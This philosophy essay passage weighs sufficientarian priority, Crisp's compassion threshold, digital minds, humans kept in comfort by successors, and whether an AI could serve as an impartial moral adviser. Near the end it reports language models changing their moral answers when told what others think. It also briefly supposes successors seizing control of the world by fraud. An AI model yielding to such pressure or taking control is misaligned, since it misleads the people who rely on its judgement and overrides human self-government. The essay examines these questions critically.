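Shulman and Bostrom also consider *super-patients*, whose interests would count for more than equally strong human interests because they had a higher moral status. Crisp's spectator would reject this idea, since she thinks a benefit matters equally whichever kind of being receives it. But unequal capacity for welfare causes a problem even without unequal moral status. Shulman and Bostrom note that if total welfare were all that mattered, humans who were no longer useful should give up everything to the super-beneficiaries and perish. As a compromise, they suggest giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. Advanced technology could create so much wealth that humans might find this at least 90 per cent as desirable as having everything. Because humans have a limited capacity for welfare, even giving them permanent priority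 would therefore take fairly few resources from the successors. In the table, the limit of 100 keeps humans below the rising line, but they can't benefit any further once they reach that limit.

Digital minds complicate Crisp's eighty years too. Shulman and Bostrom think such minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, and that a life's length should be measured by the time its owner experiences. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through eighty years in about 29 days. But companies might have an economic reason to delete minds as soon as better versions appeared. A mind deleted after a week would have lived for only about 19 years, although it could have gone on much longer. However happy those years were, they would probably not be enough by Crisp's standard, and the fortune standard would also count such a mind as badly off. It would then have priority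 over flourishing humans. Humans below the line would have to compete for help with it, and there could be billions of minds like it.

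## How much weight the threshold carries

If priority below the threshold is absolute, a billion digital minds facing deletion in their first week could have a claim on everything that keeps flourishing humans and successors above it. This follows from how strong the priority is rather than where the threshold is set. A sufficientarian could set the threshold at 60 for every being in every world and still hold that a benefit below it counts for only twice as much as an equal benefit above it. Crisp both fixes the threshold and makes the priority absolute, and the absolute priority needs a separate defence.

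He gives a hard test himself. The threshold is 25, one person is at 22, and everyone in a larger group is at 26. We can raise the one person to 24 or everyone in the group to 100. If a gain of two units isn't trivial, the Compassion Principle favours the one person, however large the group. With a million people in the group, it would favour a gain of two units over a total gain of 74 million.

Crisp thinks this is less implausible than it looks because compassion no longer applies above the threshold, so there "really is something special to be said" for helping the worst-off person that can't be said for helping the others. But that supports only some priority. We could agree that the person at 22 has a kind of claim that people at 26 lack, and still think that 74 units each for a million people matter more. Benbaji's circularity objection applies here too, since theorised compassion can't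 help show that a disputed claim is just.

A high line also makes absolute priority for people just below it harder to believe. Suppose eighty good years are exactly enough. Absolute priority then favours one more year for someone who would otherwise die at 78 over forty more years for any number of people who would otherwise die at 81. Benbaji warned that raising the line to satisfy critics would create this problem.

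### Priority that fades

*Weak sufficientarianism*, Benbaji's name for the view that priority fades to nothing at the line, avoids the bind. The size of a benefit and the number of people who get it count both above and below the line. Suppose a unit of benefit counts five times as much for someone at 0 as for someone above the line, and the extra weight falls steadily to nothing at 25. The rise from 22 to 24 is then worth 2.64, so raising even one person from 26 to 100, which is worth 74, matters far more. Setting the line higher does no harm, because the people just below it have hardly any priority.

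The drawback is that chocolates for the well off can again outweigh relief for people in pain. With these weights, raising ten people from 1 to 51 is worth just under 961, so giving the well off 961 chocolates worth one unit each would take priority.

### Large benefits and large numbers

Benbaji thinks Crisp drew the wrong lesson from the chocolates. Pain relief goes to people who are worse off, but it is also a much larger benefit to each of them, and its size may be why we prefer it. In a case he calls Michelangelo, we can give a very good chocolate to each of many badly off people, or the whole supply to a great artist whose life is already very good. The chocolate would somehow bring him to perfection, and he would paint something like the Sistine Chapel. His gain would be smaller than the others' combined gains, but Benbaji would still give him the chocolate. He concludes that the size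 of a benefit matters more than the number of people who receive it, though very large numbers can outweigh size.

The painting makes this case hard to interpret, since other people would enjoy it and many would think it valuable in itself. If the artist gets only an enormous private pleasure, it is much less clear that he should come before people who are badly off.

Benbaji's other case, One Pleasant Day to the Sick, avoids this difficulty because everyone in it is badly off. A disease will kill 100,000 young people in two days. We can cure one of them, who will then live a normal life, or give them all one very pleasant day. The pleasant days add up to about 274 years, more than one person's remaining life, but most of us would probably choose the cure. Benbaji thinks Crisp must choose the pleasant days, because the number of people who benefit matters below Crisp's threshold.

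Crisp could answer as he did about the torture chamber and the migraines, by giving extra weight to the size of a benefit. How much extra weight he would need depends on the numbers. If we ignore priority and value each benefit at the square of its size, freeing the tortured person, who gains 19 units, is worth 361. Curing 362 migraines, at one unit each, outweighs that. If we use the cube, it takes 6,860 migraines.

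Such weights make the answer depend on how we divide up our choices. If we square the size of each gift, one gift of ten units counts for 100, while ten gifts of one unit to the same person count for only 10 in total, although she ends up equally well off.

Zameska (2020), in *The Sufficientarian Alternative*, uses One Pleasant Day to defend a different kind of absolute priority, for getting people over the line, which the cure does and the pleasant days don't. Arneson objects to this kind of priority with a case in which millions of people live in conditions like those of a concentration camp. We can either improve their lives enormously without getting any of them to the line, or give one person just below it the tiny benefit she needs to reach it. Zameska accepts that we must help the one person, and argues that every theory has some implication this hard to accept. The rule also doesn't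 reliably protect the patient. If the cure left her just short of the line, the view would compare total shortfalls and favour the 100,000 pleasant days. Crisp avoids Arneson's objection because he gives no special importance to crossing the line.

### When the minimum becomes a maximum

The cases so far have been single choices, but Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, asks what would happen if a society applied absolute priority in every choice. Some people are below the line because they lack income, which he thinks a society can remedy. Others are below it because of illness, disability, accidents or crime, whatever their income. He assumes that no society could prevent or cure all of these even if it spent everything it had, but that more spending would always help someone. He offers no evidence for these assumptions, but they seem reasonable.

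His main example is a speed limit. Lowering it by one mile per hour makes each driver's trip trivially longer and spares a few people death or serious injury, so absolute priority requires the lower limit. The same argument applies to each further reduction until the roads are completely safe, cars are gone, or the damage to the economy pushes more people below the line than the change saves. Even the chocolate industry would have to close, because accidents happen when people transport chocolate. Everyone above the line would eventually give up whatever kept them there to help people who were harder and harder to help, and the guaranteed minimum would become the most that anyone could have.

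A sufficientarian could answer that absolute priority would let well-off people keep enough to go on paying for medicine and research. That is true, but the principle would let people live above the line only as a means of helping those below it. Limiting the principle to income wouldn't work either, because, as Widerquist points out, sufficiency is a matter of welfare, and Crisp's own example involves pain.

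In *Why Poverty Matters Most*, Freiman (2012) suggests that strange examples can mislead us by removing features that normally matter to our judgements. This may help with the example of artists perfected by chocolate, but speed limits are an ordinary example. Freiman also allows that sufficientarians may have to relax absolute priority, much as egalitarians let other values outweigh equality.

Widerquist thinks anyone who balks at the maximum doesn't fully believe that consumption above the line is unimportant. This is a little unfair to Crisp, whose spectator remains benevolent towards people above the line and would rather they had more. But that preference can never prevail while someone below the line could receive a non-trivial benefit. Widerquist also directs his argument at Benbaji, who has a better answer because he holds that the small pleasures of enough people can justify some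 accidents.

### Knight's charge of excess

Knight objects that absolute priority is excessive. If the threshold is 100, absolute priority ranks two people at 100 each above one at 200 and one at 99, so one person loses 100 units for the other to gain one. The same holds if ten people, or billions, must drop from 200 to 100. Crisp could reply that one unit is trivial, but Knight answers that there must then be some point at which a minute increase in a benefit takes it from counting for almost nothing to outweighing any gain above the threshold.

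Knight's two further objections are less of a threat to Crisp. One is that absolute priority ignores desert. It ranks saints at 100 and sinners at 200 above saints at 200 and sinners at 99, even if the saints deserve 200 and the sinners only 90. Crisp can reply that the spectator feels less compassion for people who are responsible for their position. The other is that absolute priority ranks three people at 300, 100 and 100 above three at 200, 200 and 99, though Knight thinks the second outcome is fairer. But the first outcome also has one more unit of welfare in total, and Crisp denies that the worse off have priority above the threshold.

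Knight uses the example of an airport deciding whether to replace a shabby terminal to show that small benefits to many people can justify serious harm to a few. A new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and pleasanter surroundings, but building it would probably cause a handful of serious injuries. Repairing the old one would injure nobody. Knight thinks it is permissible to build the new terminal. In a case from T. M. Scanlon, a man is suffering electric shocks in a transmitter room, and we can rescue him only by interrupting the broadcast of the World Cup final. Many people think we should rescue him. Knight suggests that we favour him partly because we know who he is, while the viewers are anonymous, which would make the two cases less different than they seem.

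Knight recommends that sufficientarians use finite weights, but large finite weights lead to the same problem. Suppose the line is at 100, and a unit below it is worth 101 while a unit above it is worth 1. Two people at 100 score 20,200, while one at 200 and one at 99 score 20,199, so losing one unit below the line outweighs gaining 100 above it. The weights must therefore be smaller, and they need a justification.

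### Two lines instead of one

Timmer (2022), in *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, replies to Knight by keeping absolute priority for fewer cases. He sets a low line, perhaps where people can meet their basic needs, and a high line, above which they have more than enough for a very good life. Benefits below the low line have absolute priority only over benefits above the high line. In every other conflict, the benefits are weighed against each other. With lines at 25 and 80, raising many people from 26 to 80 could outweigh raising one person from 22 to 24, but no number of gains above 80 could.

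Timmer (2024), in *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, applies a similar view to conflicts between generations and argues that finite weights aren't enough. If a unit for a deprived person counts for 100 and a unit for an affluent person counts for 1, then giving one unit each to 101 affluent people takes priority over giving one unit to a deprived person. Timmer thinks this fails to respect the unmatched urgency of deprivation.

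The two-line view still puts a minor but non-trivial gain for one deprived person ahead of an extra year of excellent life for a billion people above the high line. Timmer accepts this but replies that such cases hardly ever arise. Fewer than 300,000 people had more than $30 million in 2020, so if the high line corresponds to fortunes of that size, there aren't a billion people above it. That reply would fail in a world with billions of successors.

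Another difficulty is that the view can rank three options in a circle. Suppose we can raise one person from 22 to 24, a million people from 50 to 70, or a billion successors from 900 to 950. With finite weights, the second option can outweigh the first and the third can outweigh the second. But the first has absolute priority over the third, so whichever we choose, another option is better.

### What the threshold would cost successors

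Absolute priority could cost successors very little or ruin them, depending on how many beings are below the line and how hard they are to help. As an invented example, suppose there are 10 billion humans and the economy produces $100,000 trillion a year, nearly all of it through the work of successors. If keeping one human at a threshold of 60 costs $50,000 a year, keeping all of them there costs $500 trillion, or 0.5 per cent of output. If the economy grows tenfold and the human population doesn't grow, the share falls to 0.05 per cent.

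Suppose that a million of these humans have an incurable condition that leaves them at 5. Spending $1 trillion a year on treatment raises each patient by two units, and each doubling of that sum adds two more. Suppose also that $1 million would give one unit to one successor, and every successor is far above both of Timmer's lines. The table shows where spending on the patients would stop if only full two-unit gains counted as non-trivial.

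| Rule | Level the patients reach | Yearly cost | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority below 60 | 39 | $65,536 trillion | 66% |
| Absolute priority below 25, then five-to-one weighting | 25 | $512 trillion | 0.5% |
| Five-to-one weighting throughout | 15 | $16 trillion | 0.016% |

In the first row, spending stops only because the economy can't afford another doubling. By then, each patient's treatment costs about $65.5 billion a year. If smaller gains also counted as non-trivial, the rest of the output would go to the patients too, except what was needed to keep others from falling below the line. In the last row, spending stops at $16 trillion because the next doubling would give the patients two million units, worth ten million after weighting, while the same money would give successors sixteen million.

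The low line saves successors a great deal here only because the patients can reach it. If each step gave them one unit instead of two, and one unit was still non-trivial, $65,536 trillion would bring them only to 22, and the two-line view would cost as much as Crisp's.

Large numbers could have the same effect even if everyone were easy to help. If keeping a digital mind at the threshold cost only $1,000 a year, 100 trillion such minds would use up the entire output. Absolute priority for minds that already exist gives nobody a reason to create more of them. A society that accepted this priority could therefore limit copying, or require anyone who created a mind to provide for it.

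## Whether compassion would stop at bare comfort for humans

Successors might need few resources to keep every human free of pain, want and fear. That would give humans bare comfort, a life that may still lack achievement, self-direction or a part in shaping the future. Suppose bare comfort is a welfare level of 50. Successors could let humans govern a region of their own, which would raise each human to 70, or spend the same resources on an equal number of successors, raising each from 900 to 921. If the compassion threshold is 40, the humans are already above it and have no priority, so the successors should keep the resources if total welfare decides above the threshold. If the threshold is 60, the humans are below it and come first.

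The case for a low line is that compassion responds to suffering. In his reply to Temkin, Crisp describes the ordinary virtue as a form of benevolence, or concern for another's suffering. Kurth (2019) observes in *Compassion without Cognitivism* that philosophers with very different theories of compassion agree that a person who feels it sees someone as suffering, in some sense. Humans in bare comfort don't suffer in the ordinary sense, and if they are content, they don't feel that anything is missing. Most of us feel no compassion for a healthy, cheerful man who spends his retirement watching television, even if we think he could do more with his life. But he has already had a working life and can turn the television off whenever he likes, and humans whom successors kept in comfort might have neither advantage.

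An example in Carr's *Pity and Compassion as Social Virtues* (1999) is poor evidence about where an impartial spectator's compassion would end, though it seems to favour a low limit. In the example, people who were neither rich nor greedy would not be moved if a very rich man became only comfortably off. Carr is describing what follows from Aristotle's account of pity, which he criticises as self-centred. Aristotle thought we pity people for misfortunes that we expect might happen to us or our friends, so other rich men would pity the man. An impartial spectator can't let her own wealth affect her reaction in this way.

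### People who are poor but have everything they need

Crisp seems to place the limit of compassion above bare comfort, since he holds that "needs give out before compassion." Humans in bare comfort beside flourishing successors would be much like the poor group in his example, who have wealthy neighbours but lack nothing they need.

The presence of the wealthy may explain more of our reaction than Crisp's theory allows. Suppose everyone in the society lived as the poor do, and a visitor could give them goods that would improve their lives but that nobody needed. If the visitor should feel compassion for them, the example supports setting the threshold for compassion above the point where needs are met. If he should feel it only after wealthy neighbours had moved in, our reaction is about comparative fairness, which Crisp rejects. The urge to help seems weaker without the neighbours, though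 some of it remains if we picture the lives as drab.

Crisp also lets readers decide what counts as a basic or non-basic need. Someone who thinks people need a say in their own affairs can hold that humans in bare comfort lack something they need, so compassion for them would continue even if it ended exactly where needs do. Only readers with a shorter list of needs, such as food, shelter, health and company, have to rely on Crisp's argument to set the limit of compassion above bare comfort. His example concerns things that money can buy, and successors could give comfortable humans more and more of these without ever giving them a part in a decision.

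Crisp's estimate of eighty years of high-quality life also involves more than an absence of pain, but he thinks this may be more than enough, so the estimate sets only an upper limit. Together with his remark about needs, it puts the point where compassion stops somewhere above a short list of needs and no higher than a long and very good life, so eighty years of bare comfort could be above or below that point.

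### Compassion as a judgement

Philosophers disagree about what a compassionate person has to think, and their theories have different implications for people who are comfortable. Nussbaum (2001), in *Compassion*, a chapter of her book *Upheavals of Thought*, holds that compassion consists of three judgements:

1. Something seriously bad has happened to someone.
2. That person did not bring it on himself, or is suffering out of proportion to his fault.
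3. His good matters to the onlooker, as one of the onlooker's own ends.

Aristotle required the onlooker to believe that she or someone close to her might suffer the same thing. Nussbaum thinks this belief usually helps people care about a stranger, but that someone who already cares doesn't need it. Crisp's spectator takes up everyone's position, so she would make the third judgement, that the person matters to her, about any human. Her compassion for humans in bare comfort would therefore depend on whether something seriously bad had happened to them and whether they were to blame for it.

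The onlooker decides what is serious, and she may disagree with the person concerned. Nussbaum imagines a Roman aristocrat who weeps because his shipment of peacocks' tongues hasn't arrived in time for dinner. He begs his friend Seneca, the Stoic philosopher, for pity, and Seneca laughs. Nussbaum contrasts the aristocrat with a woman in an Indian village who is severely undernourished and has had almost no schooling. The woman has never felt healthy and believes she is living as a woman should, but development workers who hear about her are still moved. Adam Smith had made a similar point about a man who has lost his reason. The man laughs and sings, and cannot see how badly off he is, but Smith thought anyone with a spark of humanity would feel compassion for him.

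If Nussbaum is right, humans could be perfectly content with bare comfort and still be objects of compassion. But they would resemble the village woman only if what they lacked mattered in roughly the way food and schooling do. Nussbaum reports some evidence that people take such lacks seriously. Aristotle's list of occasions for pity includes having no good prospects, and slavery and loss of citizenship are central to Greek tragedy. The sociologist Candace Clark found that Americans sympathise with people who suffer political oppression, but also with people who are bored or whose vacations are ruined. Nussbaum doubts that Clark's respondents would have used the word "compassion" for the milder cases.

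Clark also found that a plight has to be bad by the standards of the person's age, sex and social class to draw sympathy. So if every human had lived in bare comfort for several generations, nobody would be unlucky compared with other humans, and ordinary sympathy might fade even though nothing had improved.

Rousseau, unlike Nussbaum, held that we measure our pity for someone by what we think that person feels, not by how bad the misfortune is. Carr also wants compassion to begin from the other person's own values, beliefs, needs and wants. On either account, humans who minded their position would get more compassion than contented ones. Some readers find it condescending to pity people who are happy with their lives. Nussbaum answers that it is more condescending to suspend one's own judgement about them. Her answer would be stronger if she could point to what the people themselves would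 think after a change. The village woman would probably be glad of better food and schooling once she had them. If contented humans tried governing themselves and then asked to go back, it would be much harder to insist that they had been badly off before.

If humans gave up control because they wanted an easier life, the people who made that choice would be partly at fault for what they had lost, but their grandchildren would not be.

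Nussbaum's theory doesn't determine where compassion stops unless we add a view of what matters in a life. In a later chapter, *Compassion: The Philosophical Debate*, she describes the Stoics, who thought that only a person's reason and moral choices mattered to a flourishing life. They regarded the loss of freedom or children as minor and compassion as a mistake. A Stoic spectator would feel no compassion for humans in bare comfort, but she would feel none for starving ones either. Almost nobody now would accept that, so anyone who thinks compassion stops at bare comfort has to explain why hunger is a serious loss and the loss of self-government is not.

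### Compassion as a feeling

Crisp (2008), in *Compassion and Beyond*, rejects Nussbaum's account and treats compassion as a feeling that need not involve any judgement. Kurth also rejects her account. His example, based on a real nurse who treated the man accused of the 2018 attack on a Pittsburgh synagogue, is a nurse who feels compassion for a mass shooter but believes he deserves his wounds. She therefore does not make the judgement about desert that Nussbaum requires. Kurth also imagines someone with family roots in Wichita who makes all three of Nussbaum's judgements about the victims of a Kansas tornado and feels only anger. Nussbaum could say that this person hasn't fully taken in what happened. The nurse is harder for her to explain, unless the nurse secretly thinks the wounds are worse than he deserves.

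Crisp's theory treats comfortable people differently depending on how he describes compassion, and Kurth complains that he describes it in several ways. One description is pain in the presence of other people's pain or distress. On this description, nothing in a contented human's life would arouse compassion, and the line would be low. He also describes it as distress at someone's *plight*. A person can be in a plight without feeling distress, as Smith's laughing man is, so this description leaves room for a higher line. Crisp had earlier reported feeling something like compassion for contented animals, which fits only the second description.

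Kurth's theory that emotions work on two levels can explain why people might be undecided. At the lower level, compassion is a rapid response to another creature's suffering and involves no concepts. At the higher level, the compassionate person sees someone as enduring a serious misfortune that merits attention. One level can respond without the other, as in people who show the bodily signs of fear but sincerely deny being afraid. Humans in bare comfort would show none of the signs of suffering that trigger the rapid response, though a thoughtful observer might still see their situation as a misfortune.

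Crisp came to doubt that compassion has much practical importance. According to Kurth, Crisp's reasons are that compassion favours relatives and members of one's own group, that it depends on who is nearby, and that reasoning can do little to correct it if it involves no beliefs. Smith thought a humane European would lose a night's sleep if he were to lose his little finger the next day, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed up China. If we feel so little when millions of strangers die, our feeling little for people who are merely comfortable is weak evidence that they have enough.

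These doubts don't directly undermine Crisp's 2003 argument, because he had already removed partiality from the spectator's compassion and had not relied on any one theory of the emotion. But if reasoning can't reshape the feeling, the spectator can't have ordinary compassion with its faults corrected. She would have something closer to what Kurth calls rational benevolence, an intellectual recognition that someone needs help, with extra weight given to the badly off. Where human compassion stops would then be very weak evidence of where her special concern should stop.

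### Judging a moment or a whole life

Crisp counts both present and lifetime welfare, but his example for lifetime welfare is stronger. In Cinema Ticket, Rich and Poor are equally badly off today and would gain equally, so only the difference between their whole lives can explain why Poor should get the ticket. In Painful Death, the dying Rich is worse off than Poor at present, but she would also gain far more at the time, and someone could favour her for that reason alone. If we could instead give either of them one unit for the next three days and nothing afterwards, their gains would be equal. Compassion would probably still favour Rich, but less clearly.

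Humans who spent their whole lives in bare comfort would be like Poor, whose present level and lifetime level are the same. For them, it matters more that some things can't be seen at any one moment. On an ordinary afternoon, the spectator would see healthy people enjoying themselves. Achieving something difficult or directing one's own life takes years, so she would notice their absence only by looking at whole lives. A spectator who judged only by moments would therefore be more likely to stop at bare comfort.

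Crisp gives present suffering a special role, suggesting in a footnote that it may be reasonable for someone to avoid severe suffering now even if this makes her life as a whole less valuable. He doesn't say that present comfort can cancel a claim. Suppose Poor is having a wonderful day and is at 100, the same as Rich, and the ticket would please them equally. If Poor's miserable life is a reason to give him the ticket on an ordinary day, it seems to be a reason today as well. Crisp's example of Anya, whose childhood was miserable but who would enjoy Disneyland as much as anyone, supports this. If present comfort doesn't cancel a claim based on a poor life, humans could be comfortable every day and still have such a claim.

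The choice between judging moments and judging whole lives would matter most to people who had lived through the change. Suppose a woman has fifty years at 80, running her own affairs, and then thirty years of bare comfort at 50. Her lifetime average is 68.75. A man born later spends all eighty years at 50. If the line is 60, her life as a whole is above it and his is below, so by the reasoning in Cinema Ticket he should come first. Ordinary sympathy might well go to her instead, because she has lost something he never had. Aristotle also includes reversals of expectation among the occasions for pity.

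### Bereavement and unfair treatment

Temkin records an objection from an editor of *Ethics*, who thought Crisp was using an "eviscerated" concept of compassion. People with very good lives often warrant compassion when someone they love dies or when others treat them unfairly. If so, compassion doesn't end at bare comfort or at any other level. Temkin agreed with the editor but let Crisp use the word in a restricted sense, because he thought the important question was whether a worse-off person could have priority when both people had good lives.

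Crisp generally answers objections of this kind by saying that they concern the ordinary virtue, while the spectator's theorised compassion tracks just claims. That answer is open to Benbaji's charge of circularity. Crisp has a better answer for bereavement in Painful Death. Someone in deep grief may be at level 5 for weeks or months, whatever the level of her life as a whole, and her present suffering can give her priority. If humans grieved as deeply for their lost place in the world, the spectator would feel compassion for them too, for as long as the grief lasted. This explains compassion for people who are grieving, but not for people who have adjusted to their loss.

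Unfair treatment is different, because it need not make anyone miserable. Suppose successors took control of the world by fraud and then made humans comfortable enough that most of them did not mind. An observer might still think that humans had a grievance that their comfort did not settle. Crisp could accept this, since he says the spectator's compassion identifies people's entitlements to "welfare-enhancing goods". People might also have rights that do not depend on being badly off, such as a right to govern themselves or to get back something that others took from them. The spectator could then feel no compassion for the humans and still think that successors had no right to rule them.

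### Three comfortable populations

How well off people in bare comfort are depends greatly on the theory of welfare. Imagine three populations, all safe, healthy and well fed for about eighty years. The Kept leave every important decision to successors, are content with this, and never think about it. The Self-governing make their own laws, run their own towns and do their own work, but have no influence elsewhere. The Displaced live exactly as the Kept do, except that they know humans no longer shape anything. The table gives the condition under which compassion would end for each population.

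| Population | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Ends if contentment contains enough enjoyment | Ends if a few simple wants, all satisfied, are enough | Ends only if a life can be good enough without self-direction |
| Self-governing | Ends if they enjoy their lives enough | Ends if their main wants are about their own lives and communities | Ends unless a good life requires influence over the wider future |
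| Displaced | Ends if the knowledge doesn't spoil too much enjoyment | Ends unless they strongly want humans to have influence, and that want counts | Ends only if a life can be good enough without self-direction |

A hedonist need not draw the line at comfort, because freedom from pain is not the same as enjoyment. A person who felt neither pleasure nor pain would have a balance of zero. The Kept are content, so they have some pleasure, but it could be faint. If their pleasures were like those of Crisp's oyster, which could never add up to the enjoyment in Haydn's life, Crisp would have to place the Kept below the line. If successors gave them intense and varied enjoyment instead, he would have to place them above it, even though they still decided nothing. For a hedonist, then, the answer depends on how much people enjoy being looked after. Self-government and knowledge of one's position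 matter only through their effect on enjoyment.

Even on a desire theory, the Kept may not be well off just because they have everything they want. Crisp ranks human lives above animal lives on this theory because human desires are more numerous and complex. By the same reasoning, a person with a few simple desires, all satisfied, may have much less welfare than someone with many complicated ones. If only unsatisfied desires mattered, a contented dog would be as well off as anybody. A theorist who counts only well-informed desires could also object that the Kept, rather like the village woman, have never thought about the alternatives.

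The Displaced have thought about them, and may badly want humans to matter again. Whether this leaves them below the line depends partly on whether such a desire counts toward their welfare. Some desire theorists count only desires about one's own life, because it seems odd that a person's welfare should fall whenever something she dislikes happens far away. A woman's desire to help decide how her city is run is about her own life, but it is less clear that this is true of a desire for humanity to have a share in governing the galaxy, with or without her.

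On an objective list theory, the Kept could fall below the line however happy they are. They can have plenty of friendship and knowledge, apart from knowledge of their own position, and if these were the only goods on the list, they could still be above the line. They would fall below it if the list also included self-direction and no amount of the other goods could make up for lacking it. The Displaced lack self-direction too, but unlike the Kept, they understand their situation. An objective list theorist who thought knowledge was good in itself could therefore rank the Displaced above the Kept, while a hedonist who thought this knowledge made the Displaced unhappy would rank them below.

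The Self-governing have the strongest claim to be above the line, because they lack only influence over the wider future. Hardly anyone alive today has a noticeable effect on the course of history. If lacking such influence were enough to make a person badly off, nearly everyone would be, including people who have the eighty good years that Crisp considers enough. One could reply that people today belong to a species that decides its own future, and that they take some part in this through their work, votes or children. But this makes the Self-governing badly off only if the standing of one's species is part of how well one's life goes. A hedonist would deny this, except where that standing affects how people feel. An objective list theorist could add it to the list, but would have to explain why someone who lives well in a small and powerless country doesn't lack something similar.

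## Whether an AI could be the impartial spectator

Humans judging whether the Kept have enough would be deciding how much to claim for themselves, and successors would be deciding how much to give up. Both could use a third party who had nothing to gain and understood what it was like to live as either. No human fits that description, but some philosophers have suggested that an AI could come closer. Whether they are right depends on the role the AI would play.

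A spectator could be a *standard*, an *adviser* or a *judge*. In tennis, the standard for calling a ball out is where it landed. A commentator who saw it land is an adviser, because her opinion is evidence of where it landed. The umpire is a judge, because his call settles the point even if he is mistaken.

Crisp's spectator is only a standard. Nobody occupies her position, whether her compassion detects people's claims or creates them. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, defends such imaginary observers against the objection that no human could see things as they do. He replies that we need only predict how an observer would react, just as we can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. An AI could be a good adviser without resembling the spectator, if it reliably predicted her reactions. Even an AI with all her qualities would be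 an adviser or a judge rather than the standard itself, because we could always ask whether it really had those qualities.

### What a spectator needs

*Impartial Spectators and Legislators* describes Smith's spectator as an imagined "impartial and well-informed" onlooker. *Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator is Neither Divine nor an Ideal Observer* defends a modest reading, on which this onlooker has the limits of human imagination and can be wrong. The American philosopher Roderick Firth set a much higher standard in 1952 with his "ideal observer". Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, list six conditions that Firth's observer meets:

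1. She knows every non-moral fact.
2. She can picture and use all these facts at once.
3. She has no interest in favouring any particular person or thing.
4. Emotions do not sway her.
5. Her judgements are consistent.
6. She is otherwise a normal person.

Firth's observer knows all the facts, because picking out only the morally relevant ones would already assume an answer about what morality is. Benbaji argues that Crisp makes a similar circular assumption when he limits the spectator's compassion to just claims. Firth's observer also differs from Crisp's spectator on the fourth condition, because it has no compassion.

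Piper (1991), in *Impartiality, Compassion, and Modal Imagination*, explains what it would take to grasp someone else's life vividly. On her account, a compassionate person understands what a sufferer is feeling, feels sympathy in response, and is reliably disposed to help. A person can fail at this in two opposite ways. Someone who skims a charity's letter and throws it away has registered the words but not the suffering, which Piper calls self-absorption. Someone so overwhelmed by the letter that he can't reach for his chequebook has let another person's suffering replace his own reactions, which she calls vicarious possession. A compassionate person avoids both by keeping the other's suffering and her own response equally vivid but distinct. Piper uses the term *strict impartiality* for being biased neither towards oneself nor towards the other person.

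Strict impartiality requires applying a principle evenhandedly, but it doesn't determine which principle to apply. Nor does it require giving everyone's interests equal weight. Piper thinks an official handing out housing funds would be biased if he gave the interests of billionaire developers the same weight as those of the homeless. So an AI could be perfectly impartial and follow the priority view, or Crisp's principle with the threshold at 40, 60 or anywhere else. If anything about the spectator determines where priority for the badly off ends, it is her compassion rather than her impartiality.

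An AI could clearly know more than a human spectator, and could perhaps consider more lives at once. Piper admits that imagining people's states with equal vividness gets harder as their number grows, and suggests that we might compare them in pairs. Ten billion humans make about 50 billion billion pairs, so even an AI would probably have to group similar lives together.

More data would not be enough to compare satisfaction between individuals. Piper imagines that everyone has a mole on the forehead that turns from pink to blue as they become more satisfied. One person's mole turns bright blue when she receives $500, and another's only when he receives $500,000. We can't tell which of them is more satisfied, because the same shade might go with different amounts of satisfaction in different people. An AI that could read every human brain and every successor's internal states would have the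 same trouble telling whether a successor was at 1,000 when a human was at 80.

Consistency is easier to test. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine language models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then told them, without giving any reason, that experts or most people favoured one answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2 per cent of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right one and gave up 31.8 per cent of their right answers when pushed towards the wrong one. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models could not tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure on moral matters.

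That conclusion is less secure than it looks. Without any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 per cent of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, pressure towards the benchmark's answers and pressure away from them will have about the same effect. A more worrying result is how often the models changed their answers when they were merely told what other people thought. GPT-4o did so on about one moral question in seven, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about two in three. These are old models, and newer ones may be steadier. But an AI that moved the compassion threshold from 60 to 40 because someone mentioned a majority would be no use as an adviser, let alone a judge.

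### Whether the spectator merges people

The ability to enter into every life at once brings its own danger. John Rawls complained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the utilitarians' sympathetic spectator experiences everyone's desires as if they were his own, and so treats a whole society like a single person. It makes sense for one person to put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache. Making one person suffer to spare others is different, because the person who suffers doesn't get the benefit.

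On Piper's account, a spectator who merged people in this way would be vicariously possessed by everyone rather than compassionate. Crisp likewise says that his spectator "recognizes the distinction between persons".

This answers Rawls only in part. He objected to how the spectator adds up gains and losses as well as to how she sees people, and Crisp's spectator still adds, so enough migraines could outweigh one person's torture. She could avoid this by comparing the tortured person with each migraine sufferer separately, since the tortured person would have the stronger claim each time, however many migraines there were. But a spectator who only compared pairs would also rescue one person from torture rather than a million people whose torture was very slightly milder. Crisp wants the number of people affected to matter, so his spectator has to add in at least some cases.

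Whether an AI merged people would depend on the rule it followed. Humans who follow a utilitarian rule merge people too. Engineers often build systems to maximise a single score, and a person could easily become one more term in a sum, but engineers could also program an AI to compare people in pairs or to give absolute priority to anyone below 60.

### The case for an artificial adviser

Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that would help people live up to their own values. A user would tell it what she cares about, and it would gather the relevant facts and rank her options. Someone who worries about farm animals could ask it to recommend a restaurant, and a health official could ask which response to an epidemic would work best without violating patients' privacy.

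Their case for such help rests mainly on how badly people do without it. In the 1990s, outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, but nobody imposed them for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death. Rare disasters alarm us more than familiar ones. Ordinary compassion has the same weakness, and an adviser without this weakness might notice people who were mildly deprived for eighty years but never dramatically enough to attract attention.

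This adviser takes its values from whoever is using it, so it would not be Crisp's spectator. If asked about Temkin's daughters, it would tell Temkin to hide the $20 bill for Becky and tell Crisp that neither sister had a better claim in justice. It could still help both men by pointing out consequences they had missed. In Giubilini and Savulescu's example, the software tells a committed utilitarian to give half her income to charity. She may decide to give a third, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all. The only values the adviser would impose on everyone are some basic limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal, which a panel of moral experts could help set.

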